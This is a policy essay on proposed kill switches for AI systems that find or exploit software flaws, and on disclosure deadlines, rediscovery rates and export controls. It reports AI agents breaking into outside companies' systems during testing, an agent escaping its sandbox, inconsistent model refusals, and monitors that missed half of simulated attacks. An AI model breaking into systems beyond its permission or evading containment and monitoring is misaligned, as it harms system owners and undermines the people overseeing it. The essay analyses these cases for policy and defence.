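# Should AI systems that find or exploit software flaws carry a mandatory kill switch?

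## What it would mean to halt an AI system that finds or uses software flaws

AI models can now find security flaws that a program's makers missed and write working attacks that exploit them. Software companies use this ability to repair their products, and intruders use it to break into other people's software. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken into outside companies' systems during testing. Politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed various forms of "kill switch", a way to stop an AI system quickly when it becomes dangerous. The term covers very different measures, such as blocking a single customer or cutting off a building full of computers.

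### Finding a flaw, proving it and using it

Suppose a company sells an electronic lock for the front doors of apartment buildings. Residents type a code to get in, but because of a programming mistake, the lock also opens for any code that is much too long. That mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which lets someone make the software do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is the computer code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case a long string of digits. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it or has not fixed it. The manufacturer removes the flaw with a patch, a change to the lock's software. Until a building installs the patch, its door still opens to anyone who has heard about the trick.

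A tenant who buys one of these locks, studies it at home and spots the mistake has found a flaw. If she types a long code into her own lock and it opens, she has proved the flaw exists. If she does the same at a stranger's building, she has broken in. The only difference is permission, which American prosecutors also consider. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told them to focus, under the main federal hacking statute, on people who had no authorisation to enter a computer or who knowingly went beyond the part open to them. The policy exempts good-faith security research, which does not include looking for flaws in order to extort the owner.

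The experience of Cloudflare, whose network protects millions of internet applications from attack, suggests that defenders need proof that a flaw can be exploited. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how its security team ran Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had shared with invited partners, on more than fifty collections of the company's own code. Other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs but tended not to establish whether anyone could exploit them. Mythos Preview also tested suspected flaws in an isolated environment and revised its findings when a test failed. This mattered because AI tools produce far more hedged findings than solid ones, and a person has to read and dismiss each false lead. The team can act on a finding that comes with a working proof. A rule that let AI systems look for flaws but not write exploits would therefore remove much of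 what made the model useful for repair. Cloudflare also acknowledged that the same capabilities would speed up attacks in the wrong hands.

How much a proof helps an attacker depends on how complete it is. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who write such proofs. Some accepted a demonstration that merely crashes the program, while others required automated code that anyone can run with the same result, which is nearly ready to use in an attack. One interviewee recalled a full exploit that reached the wrong people and harmed several organisations. Another compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill somebody. There is little time to reconsider after a flaw is disclosed, since attackers have in some cases begun using one within 22 minutes.

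Finding software flaws and proving they can be exploited are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone preparing a patch or a break-in, and concedes that restrictions have hindered good-faith work. OpenAI responded by sorting users as well as requests. With its GPT‑5.5 model, it offered vetted defenders code review and patch checking, and reserved a more permissive version for specialists who need to prove in a controlled environment that a flaw is exploitable.

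### What triggers the switch, who pulls it, what stops, and when

AI has no single off switch, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out, and companies are instead assembling layers of detection and interruption. "Halt" is therefore a clearer term than "kill switch". It means any forced stop of an AI system, from blocking one request to shutting down the whole model. There are four questions to ask about a halt.

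A halt could be triggered when the system finds a flaw, writes an exploit, or uses an exploit without permission, or when the people running it lose control of it. If finding a flaw were enough, Cloudflare's repair work would have stopped at the first flaw it found. Halting the system when it writes an exploit would let it search for flaws but prevent it from proving that they can be exploited. Unauthorised use matches the harm much more closely, but a monitor cannot detect permission from the code alone. It also needs information about who owns the target and what the owner agreed to. Loss of control instead concerns the limits that people set for an agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or browser). An agent that leaves its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it during a test, has crossed such a limit even if it has not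 yet attacked anyone.

The wording of a trigger can also cause trouble, because a law that ordered a halt for "zero-day exploits" would have to choose among several definitions. The NIST glossary entry *zero day attack*, from the US standards institute, refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability without specifying who did not know about it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from a long-established centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists three definitions in use for a zero-day exploit: one released before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows of the flaw. If the lock company learns of its mistake on Monday and has a patch on Friday, an AI-written exploit released on Wednesday is a zero-day exploit under the second definition but not the first.

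A model's own refusals are the closest thing to a built-in kill switch, since developers train models to refuse some requests. Cloudflare found that these refusals do occur but are inconsistent. Mythos Preview declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's surroundings, though the code was the same. In another case it confirmed several serious bugs but would not write a demonstration. Cloudflare concluded that refusals cannot be the only safeguard. Developers add safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The classifiers also block some harmless work, and these errors are called false positives.

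The people who can halt an AI system know different things about it and have different reasons to hesitate. The business that runs an agent can stop it, as can the developer that hosts the model or the cloud provider that owns the machines. A government can order any of them to act. The developer usually knows most about what its model is doing, but it also has the most to lose. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation doubts that companies would use a switch even where building one is trivial. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes him as saying "the incentives are just not aligned", because a shutdown would harm a company's operations and competitive position. An official doesn't face those losses, but will often know less about the incident and may act for the wrong reasons. In June 2026, the US government took two Anthropic models offline using what the law professor Alan Rozenshtein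 called a "standardless export letter".

In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and their co-authors. It describes "intervention levels" that run from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has technical control of the switch there, which may not be the company that made the model. Every level allows both narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block one address or sever many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything in the building.

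| What stops | Who can stop it | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The model's own refusal, or the developer's safety classifier | Nobody except the person asking |
| One session or agent | The business running the agent, or the developer | Anyone relying on that task |
| One customer account | The developer or software supplier | Everyone at that customer |
| One network address | The network operator | Other users of the same address |
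| One chip | The data centre's operator | Other work on that chip |
| One model, wherever its developer hosts it | The developer | All the model's users |
| A whole data centre | Its owner or operator | Every customer of the facility |

At least one company sells a product that covers several of these rows. According to Axios, the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce, can halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

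Feldgoise and colleagues stress that different incidents need different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model as an ordinary customer, the developer can restrict that customer's access, or a network operator can filter the address. If an agent has escaped its test environment and the company running it has not noticed, there may be no account to close, and several owners may have to take broader measures to stop the agent. Whoever gives the order has to establish, in the middle of an intrusion, where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Vermeer regards a local cut-off as technically trivial ("you literally unplug a cable") and a worldwide one as almost impossible, though he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

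Some halts act before any harm is done. A refusal does, because the exploit is never created, and so would a halt triggered by a model's capabilities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable thresholds, such as a model's ability to replicate itself unaided, that would oblige a developer to stop or add security before anything had gone wrong. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests building the halt into hardware, so that each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Early halts prevent the most harm but also block the most harmless work, because nobody can yet tell defenders from attackers.

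Later halts can be far more selective, provided somebody notices the problem in time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI changed its procedure. An automated monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, knowing how the incident had unfolded. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, running it ten times on each, according to the same Axios account. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, caught 12 only in some runs, and missed 20 every time, so even a perfect kill switch that relied on it would not have been used in half of the attacks.

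### How industry does it

Chemical plants and refineries have had emergency shutdown systems for decades, and advocates of an AI kill switch often have something like them in mind. NIST's *Safety Instrumented System* defines such a system as sensors, a logic unit and final control elements, such as valves, that together take a process to a safe state "when predetermined conditions are violated". If the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the valve opens without anyone having to decide.

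The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends that a plant's shutdown system be independent enough of the ordinary controls that one fault does not disable both. It also recommends parts that move to the safe position when they lose power or signal, the same principle as Nitzberg's chip. Even in a well-designed plant, the HSE assumes that an operator will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, and with exceptional care no better than one time in a hundred. An AI monitor that alerts a member of staff also relies on a person to act correctly, which may be one reason OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

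A shutdown system can fail by stopping the plant needlessly or by not working when a hazard occurs. A needless stop is visible, but the other failure can go undetected for years. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that its probability grows until a test reveals the fault. Designers also trade one failure against the other. IEEE's overview *Safety Systems* describes arrangements in which sensors vote on whether to stop the plant. If either of two sensors can stop it, the system misses fewer hazards but causes more needless stops. If two out of three must agree, one broken sensor can neither stop the plant by itself nor prevent a stop in an emergency. A mandate for AI could adopt the regular testing and the independence without much difficulty.

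The trigger is harder to apply to AI systems because a gauge can measure pressure but not whether the person asking about a flaw means to repair it. The safe state is also difficult to apply. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires that a single human action start the stop, that the stop hold until someone resets it by hand, and that it create no additional hazards. Designers must also ensure that the person deciding whether to press the button need not consider the effects. For example, a worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press should not have to think about lost production.

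Pausing one test agent comes close to that standard, since little depends on the agent and the developer can restart it, but switching off a model that thousands of businesses rely on does not. Answering CSET's questions about the least disruptive intervention means weighing the effects of stopping, which the machinery standard is meant to spare the worker. Even in industry, switching off is not always safe. The HSE notes that some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling, to stay out of danger, and the ISO standard exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Similarly, halting an AI system that has already handed over a working exploit prevents it from producing another but does not recall the first.

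### The case for a mandate and the case against it

Supporters can argue that agents act faster than the people who supervise them, that the company best placed to stop one has commercial reasons to wait, and that a shutdown capability nobody has built and tested beforehand will probably fail when it is needed. None of these arguments depends on predicting the end of humanity. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, treats the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as warnings. It says that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days, and that a human who did the same would face criminal charges. Lieu is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on the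 same website, he argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut such models down. On this view, a mandate would settle in advance who may act.

Opponents reply that the switch would mostly stop defenders rather than attackers. Defenders use identifiable accounts with companies that obey the law, so a halt reaches them easily. An attacker can move to another provider or to an open-weight model, whose public parameters let anyone with the hardware run it. Delay also harms defenders more than it once did. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC New Zealand, warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which leaves less time to patch.

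The switch itself also poses a danger. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, compares it with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others misuse that access. A remote off switch for AI that runs banking, power or water systems would likewise attract anyone who wanted to stop those services. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists made a related argument and called for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead of a switch.

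The comparison with the chip seems to be a stronger argument against new remote controls in hardware than against a duty on developers. A company that serves a model from its own computers can already cut it off, and requiring it to rehearse doing so adds little that an intruder could steal. Testing and resilience can also work alongside a halt. Under the machinery standard, an emergency stop may supplement other safeguards but not replace them. The objection about defenders is harder to answer, and its force depends on what triggers the halt. It is close to decisive if the halt begins when a system finds or proves a flaw, but much weaker if the halt begins when an agent enters a system without permission, though by then the intrusion has started.

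## The disclosure rules for people who find software flaws, and how AI strains them

For more than two decades, people who look for flaws in other companies' software have followed a custom called coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure. They tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish the details after it is fixed or a deadline passes. The custom restricts what they do with a flaw but doesn't require them to stop looking for others. That makes it the main alternative to halting an AI system when it finds a flaw, although AI now finds flaws faster than many software makers can fix them.

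### From a private report to publication

The tenant who noticed that her electronic lock opens for any code that is too long would first write to the lock company, explaining how to reproduce the flaw and when she plans to publish it. The company would then confirm the flaw, work out which of its products have it, and write and test a patch. If nobody answered, or if several manufacturers used the same software, she could ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact the companies involved and negotiate a publication date. Once the patch is ready, the company or the coordinator tells owners what to install in a public advisory. The flaw also gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. In the sequence that CERT/CC describes, the record then goes to a US government database. The finder often holds back the full technical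 details for a few more weeks while owners install the patch.

Two simpler practices came first. Some finders told only the maker and then kept quiet, which left the maker free to do nothing, since customers could not complain about a flaw they had never heard of. Others published everything immediately, a practice known as full disclosure. This pressured the maker to act, but attackers learned of the flaw on the same day as the people who had to fix it.

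Reporting a flaw privately, with a deadline for publication, was a compromise. CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that from 9 October that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or a fix that requires changing an established standard. CERT/CC will therefore sometimes publish a flaw that owners cannot yet repair, and makers who know this have a reason to release a patch quickly.

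The best-known deadline comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, a maker had 90 days to release a patch. If the maker met that deadline, Google published the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. The extra 30 days were meant to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021). In a 2020 trial, Google had published everything on day 90. If the maker missed the deadline, Google published on day 90, unless a patch was close enough to justify a 14-day grace period. The maker had only seven days to release a patch if attackers were already using the flaw.

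In a further change in July 2025, Google began naming the affected product within a week of telling its maker about a flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about this. Early notice lets customers prepare for a patch, but it also reveals to everyone else which product to search, which is a bigger risk when an AI model can do the searching.

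### Governments and unpatched flaws

Project Zero and CERT/CC set their own deadlines, but some governments have made parts of disclosure compulsory. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027. The Act's reporting duties began in September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These reporting duties apply to the manufacturer, not the finder, and do not cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

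China has gone further since September 2021, requiring makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, usually well before a patch exists. Finders may not pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 suggested that the reporting rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days. A short deadline for telling a government therefore serves a very different purpose from one for telling the public.

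The United States does not require private finders to report flaws to the government, but its agencies also find and buy flaws themselves. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, governs what the agencies do with them. A board drawn from intelligence, military and civilian agencies decides whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for espionage, policing or military use. The board considers how many people depend on the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. Each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. A flaw that an AI company's model finds falls outside this process unless an agency obtains the details.

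### Disclosure compared with a halt

All these rules apply after somebody has found a flaw, and they determine who hears about it and when. Most treat the discovery as useful, because a flaw that nobody reports stays in the product. Negotiators later made the same assumption in export law when they exempted vulnerability disclosure from controls on hacking tools. A halt instead governs the person or system that finds the flaw.

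Disclosure can get a flaw fixed. Once an organization installs the software maker's patch, it no longer matters how many attackers knew about the flaw or whether an AI model told them. Switching off the AI system that found the flaw leaves it in every copy of the software. A halt may also do harm if the system stops before anyone has read its findings and the maker never hears about them. A law that required a halt at discovery would at least have to ensure that somebody saved the finding and sent it to the maker, and most of the benefit would then come from that disclosure.

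Disclosure works only if the finder is willing to report the flaw, and criminals have no reason to. It also depends on someone pausing between finding a flaw and using it. An AI agent may do both within one task, without a person deciding to, and a 90-day disclosure deadline is irrelevant to an intrusion that lasts an afternoon. A kill switch can end that intrusion, or cut off a customer before the model finishes writing an exploit.

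A kill switch conflicts with disclosure mainly when it halts the AI system as soon as it finds a flaw, because this cuts off the reports that disclosure relies on. Supporters of such a halt could still argue that some flaws are better left unfound, at least until the maker has time to fix them. Whether they are right depends largely on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

### How often two people find the same flaw

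Researchers call this rediscovery, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated a rate of 15% to 20% a year.

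Differences in the data probably explain part of the gap. The exploits RAND studied came from people who meant to keep them secret and presumably preferred flaws that were hard to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of reported bugs in products such as browsers, where many researchers search the same code.

If the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 5.7% a year, and the risk is constant over time, the chance of rediscovery within the 90 days that a maker traditionally has is about 1.4% (1 − 0.943^(90/365)). At 20% a year, it is about 5.4%, or roughly one flaw in nineteen. On these numbers, waiting 90 days seemed to carry little risk.

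Assuming a constant risk may understate it. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days and just over 21% within 120 days. Most of the duplicates came early, perhaps because researchers tend to turn to the same code at the same time. The 5.4% figure could therefore have been far too low for some products even before people began using AI models to look for flaws.

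AI could raise the rate of rediscovery simply by increasing the amount of searching. If people and their models searched a program ten times as hard, and the risk of rediscovery rose in proportion, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days would go from 1.4% to about 13%, or from 5.4% to about 42%. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody has measured a tenfold increase.

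Using the same or similar models could raise the rediscovery rate further. Two researchers working on their own may well notice different mistakes because their training and habits differ, but they are more likely to get overlapping answers if they give the same code to the same model. Different companies' models may also share strengths and blind spots. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company already sees more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no figure.

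A recent case seems to fit. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another security company, Wiz, independently discovered and reported that flaw and a second one. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says instead that Wiz and others verified what Calif had found. If OpenAI's account is correct, two teams found the same serious flaw in very old, heavily used software before a patch came out, but one case can't show how often this happens.

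Rediscovery may also fall eventually, because software makers can run the same models on their own code before release and remove the flaws that others would otherwise find. The remaining flaws would be those that current models miss. The decline will take longer for old software with few maintainers, and each new model may expose more flaws.

For now, a higher rate of rediscovery weakens the case for a halt at discovery. In 2017, stopping one finder would probably have kept a flaw unknown for months or years. If many people run similar models, someone else is more likely to find the flaw, possibly someone who doesn't intend to report it. A halt that covered every capable system would reduce the rate, but it would have to reach open-weight models on private hardware. Yearly reviews of the flaws that US agencies keep secret also made more sense when there was perhaps a one-in-seventeen chance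 that somebody else would find a given flaw between reviews.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both responded by shortening their deadlines. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announces that Google's Project Zero will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and that this deadline will fall to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028. Project Zero will no longer allow an extra 30 days for installing patches. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy.

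If a maker releases a patch on day 83, the change cuts the delay before publication from 30 days to seven. A maker that releases one on day 47 temporarily gains time, because Google will publish on day 90 instead of day 77. Under the 30-day rule, neither maker would have a patch ready before the details came out.

Anthropic announced its own change three days after Google. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the disclosure deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 if the flaw is of high or critical severity, and to 45 otherwise. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that this gives maintainers of open-source projects two thirds less time to fix a serious flaw. Anthropic will also aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30.

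| Policy | Time from report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw | Wait for full details after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Possibly sooner | No fixed time |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | Google's separate policy applies | None |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
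| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | May publish without consent | No fixed time |

Anthropic and Google disagree about what a patch reveals. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before it releases full technical details, while Google considers such a wait pointless. Google's view fits cases where attackers began using a flaw within 22 minutes of its disclosure. But the wait may do some good, because full details could help less capable attackers who cannot work from the patch alone.

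Project Zero and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. But a serious flaw does more damage if an attacker finds it, which seems a good reason to fix it first. Project Zero publishes only flaws of substantial severity, so it needs the distinction less than Anthropic, which reports many minor ones.

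If the risk of rediscovery stays constant over time, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 offsets a threefold rise in that risk. With the tenfold rise imagined above, the chance of a second discovery within 30 days would be about 5% on RAND's figure and 17% on the higher one, each still about three times the 2017 chance with a 90-day deadline.

The makers that Google consulted worried that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that a tight deadline could push engineers to fix Google's reports ahead of more severe ones, and that some companies might conclude they could never comply and stop trying. Google decided on gradual reductions partly for these reasons. Anthropic will negotiate a longer timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and those that require a change to an internet standard.

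The makers' objections seem most serious when a maker lacks the people to fix flaws, rather than the motivation. A deadline works well on a large company that could fix a flaw in two weeks but would rather do something else. It does much less to speed up a volunteer with a day job and forty other reports, so shortening it mainly gives attackers the details sooner.

### The burden on maintainers

The first problem AI caused for many maintainers was a flood of worthless reports. One example is curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The share of reports that proved genuine had once been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025, as people submitted convincing AI-written reports of flaws that did not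 exist. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for such submissions.

AI had also helped curl. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher sent the project a list of possible problems he had found with AI tools, and the team fixed around fifty bugs as a result. His list was more useful than the worthless reports largely because he knew how to use the tools and had checked their output. A halt that began whenever an AI system reported a flaw would treat his list and those reports the same way.

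Genuine reports now cause difficulties too. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits and OpenAI began Patch the Planet, a programme that uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source software and helps maintainers fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the firm's engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 other reports to 19 projects. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of those vulnerabilities had been patched.

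Much of the work is sorting the findings. Before maintainers see findings from Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits reproduce each one, reassess its severity and remove duplicates. OpenAI acknowledges that without this step, its models' false positives could add to an already overwhelming backlog. Anthropic pays six outside firms for similar checks. They confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but their capacity limits how many Anthropic can report. Anthropic has sent more than half of its reports to maintainers without such a check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

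Some projects want reports sent to them unsorted. Anthropic's model found fifty more inputs that crashed the Firefox browser in the time it took the company to validate and submit one flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without validating each case. A small volunteer project could not go through such a list, but Mozilla employs engineers who can. Some mistakes are so common that reporting them one at a time makes little sense. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, envisions automated tools that would distribute fixes for these mistakes across many projects.

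AI laboratories' policies reflect this shortage of human attention. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large number of findings. Anthropic also labels reports that began with AI and includes a proposed patch where it can. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each automated finding. It does not commit OpenAI to a deadline, and the company usually publishes only with the maker's consent. OpenAI may publish without consent in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw or the maker does not respond.

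OpenAI's approach puts less pressure on overworked maintainers, but also on negligent makers. Anthropic's deadlines look stricter, but the company has not always kept to them. Around three weeks after it launched its public list of findings, the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and that 168 more would do the same within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have been sensible in individual cases, but makers will take a deadline less seriously if they expect the finder to let it pass.

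AI developers can also influence disclosure through their contracts, whereas a human researcher who finds a flaw with ordinary tools does not usually need the toolmaker's permission to report it. Anthropic initially restricted what the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos Preview, could tell others about their findings. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed these limits in May after the congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others".

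A central body could take over some of the sorting, and a US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. If several laboratories sent it their findings, its staff could combine duplicates and send each maintainer a single report. They could also measure rediscovery, which no laboratory can do well with only its own data. But the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of unpatched flaws, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. American agencies might also want to use some of these flaws, so the clearinghouse would need a clear rule on whether its contents go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

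### Two disclosures without a halt

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is probably the best example of disclosure working well for an AI discovery. Such schemes let a computer verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The AI model Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

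A researcher posted the attack on HAWK to the standards project's public mailing list on 28 July 2026. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the post (Qtonic Quantum, 2026). Qtonic Quantum warns against reading the 17 hours as the time needed to evaluate the attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) treated the finding as evidence of both the promise of AI and the difficulty of designing security for the future.

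If a rule had forced Mythos Preview to stop when it found the weakness, HAWK might have remained a candidate. Someone could have discovered the attack years later, when banks and browsers depended on the scheme. But HAWK was an unusually easy case because no working product was at risk. Publishing the attack endangered nobody, and the designers could solve the problem by withdrawing their proposal.

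The PHP flaws were a harder test, because attackers could have used them to run their own code on a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI and its partners kept the details private for about two months while PHP's maintainers prepared patches and companies such as Cloudflare worked on other protections. Krazit writes that the plan nearly succeeded but broke down at release, on 21 October. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many site owners took their websites offline beforehand as a precaution. Meanwhile, the model that had found one of the flaws remained available to look for more.

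*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has since proposed for flaws of this kind. Maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it. Organisations that protect many others then get early access, followed by governments and, once plans are settled, a wider group of companies. After the patch comes out, the participants publish guidance and continue to help. Maintainers have the final say over who gets early access. Each additional recipient can prepare but may also leak the flaw, and OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

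OpenAI has also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to repair their own systems after losing administrative access. It imagines that continuous scanning of the whole internet could eventually either alert the owners of vulnerable sites or patch the sites directly. An AI system that patched sites directly would enter computers through their flaws, much as an attacker does. A halt triggered by the use of an exploit would stop it, while a halt triggered by unauthorised use would stop it only when the owner had not agreed to the repair.

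## The 2013 export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013, 41 governments agreed to control exports of tools for breaking into other people's computers. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, and they defined the tools by what the software does. The United States' draft rule to implement the agreement also covered research and products that defenders rely on. American officials dropped the draft, spent two years renegotiating the international text, and had no rule in force until March 2022. The 2013 controls are the closest precedent for a law that would halt an AI system because it can find or exploit software flaws.

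### What the governments agreed to control

Members of the agreement, called the Wassenaar Arrangement, keep shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods that their companies need a licence to export. Members change the lists by consensus at a meeting each December. Each government then applies the changes through its own law, so the same words can have different effects in different countries.

Britain proposed the 2013 controls on hacking tools. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* links them to products such as FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System, which governments could use to take over a suspect's phone or computer. The sellers advertised how well these products evaded security software, and FinFisher's maker boasted of getting past 40 antivirus programs. Privacy International and others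 had campaigned for two years for controls on such sales.

The new entry covered "intrusion software", defined by two conditions. First, the software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protections such as sandboxing. Second, it had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carried out instructions from outside. Many exploits meet the second condition. The definition excluded a few common tools, including debuggers, which programmers use to trace mistakes.

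The governments controlled equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes technical knowledge. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), John King, a British export control official, gave the reasons for leaving out intrusion software itself. Each piece of it is different, and any infected device could be an export violation, so a traveller with a virus on her laptop might have broken the law at the border.

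Suppose an exploit for the electronic lock met the definition of intrusion software. The exploit could cross a border without a licence, but a program specially designed to generate such exploits would need one, and so would private notes on how to write the exploit. The control on notes caused much of the later trouble, because the lock company may need the same notes to reproduce and fix the flaw.

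Privacy International welcomed the agreement but immediately warned that the definition of intrusion software was too broad and could cover more products than intended. It considered a French proposal adopted at the same meeting, on systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole country, too narrow. The French text applied only to systems that met a long list of conditions, and Privacy International feared that some of the worst products would escape. Industry later raised far fewer objections to the French text than to the intrusion software controls.

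### The American draft of May 2015

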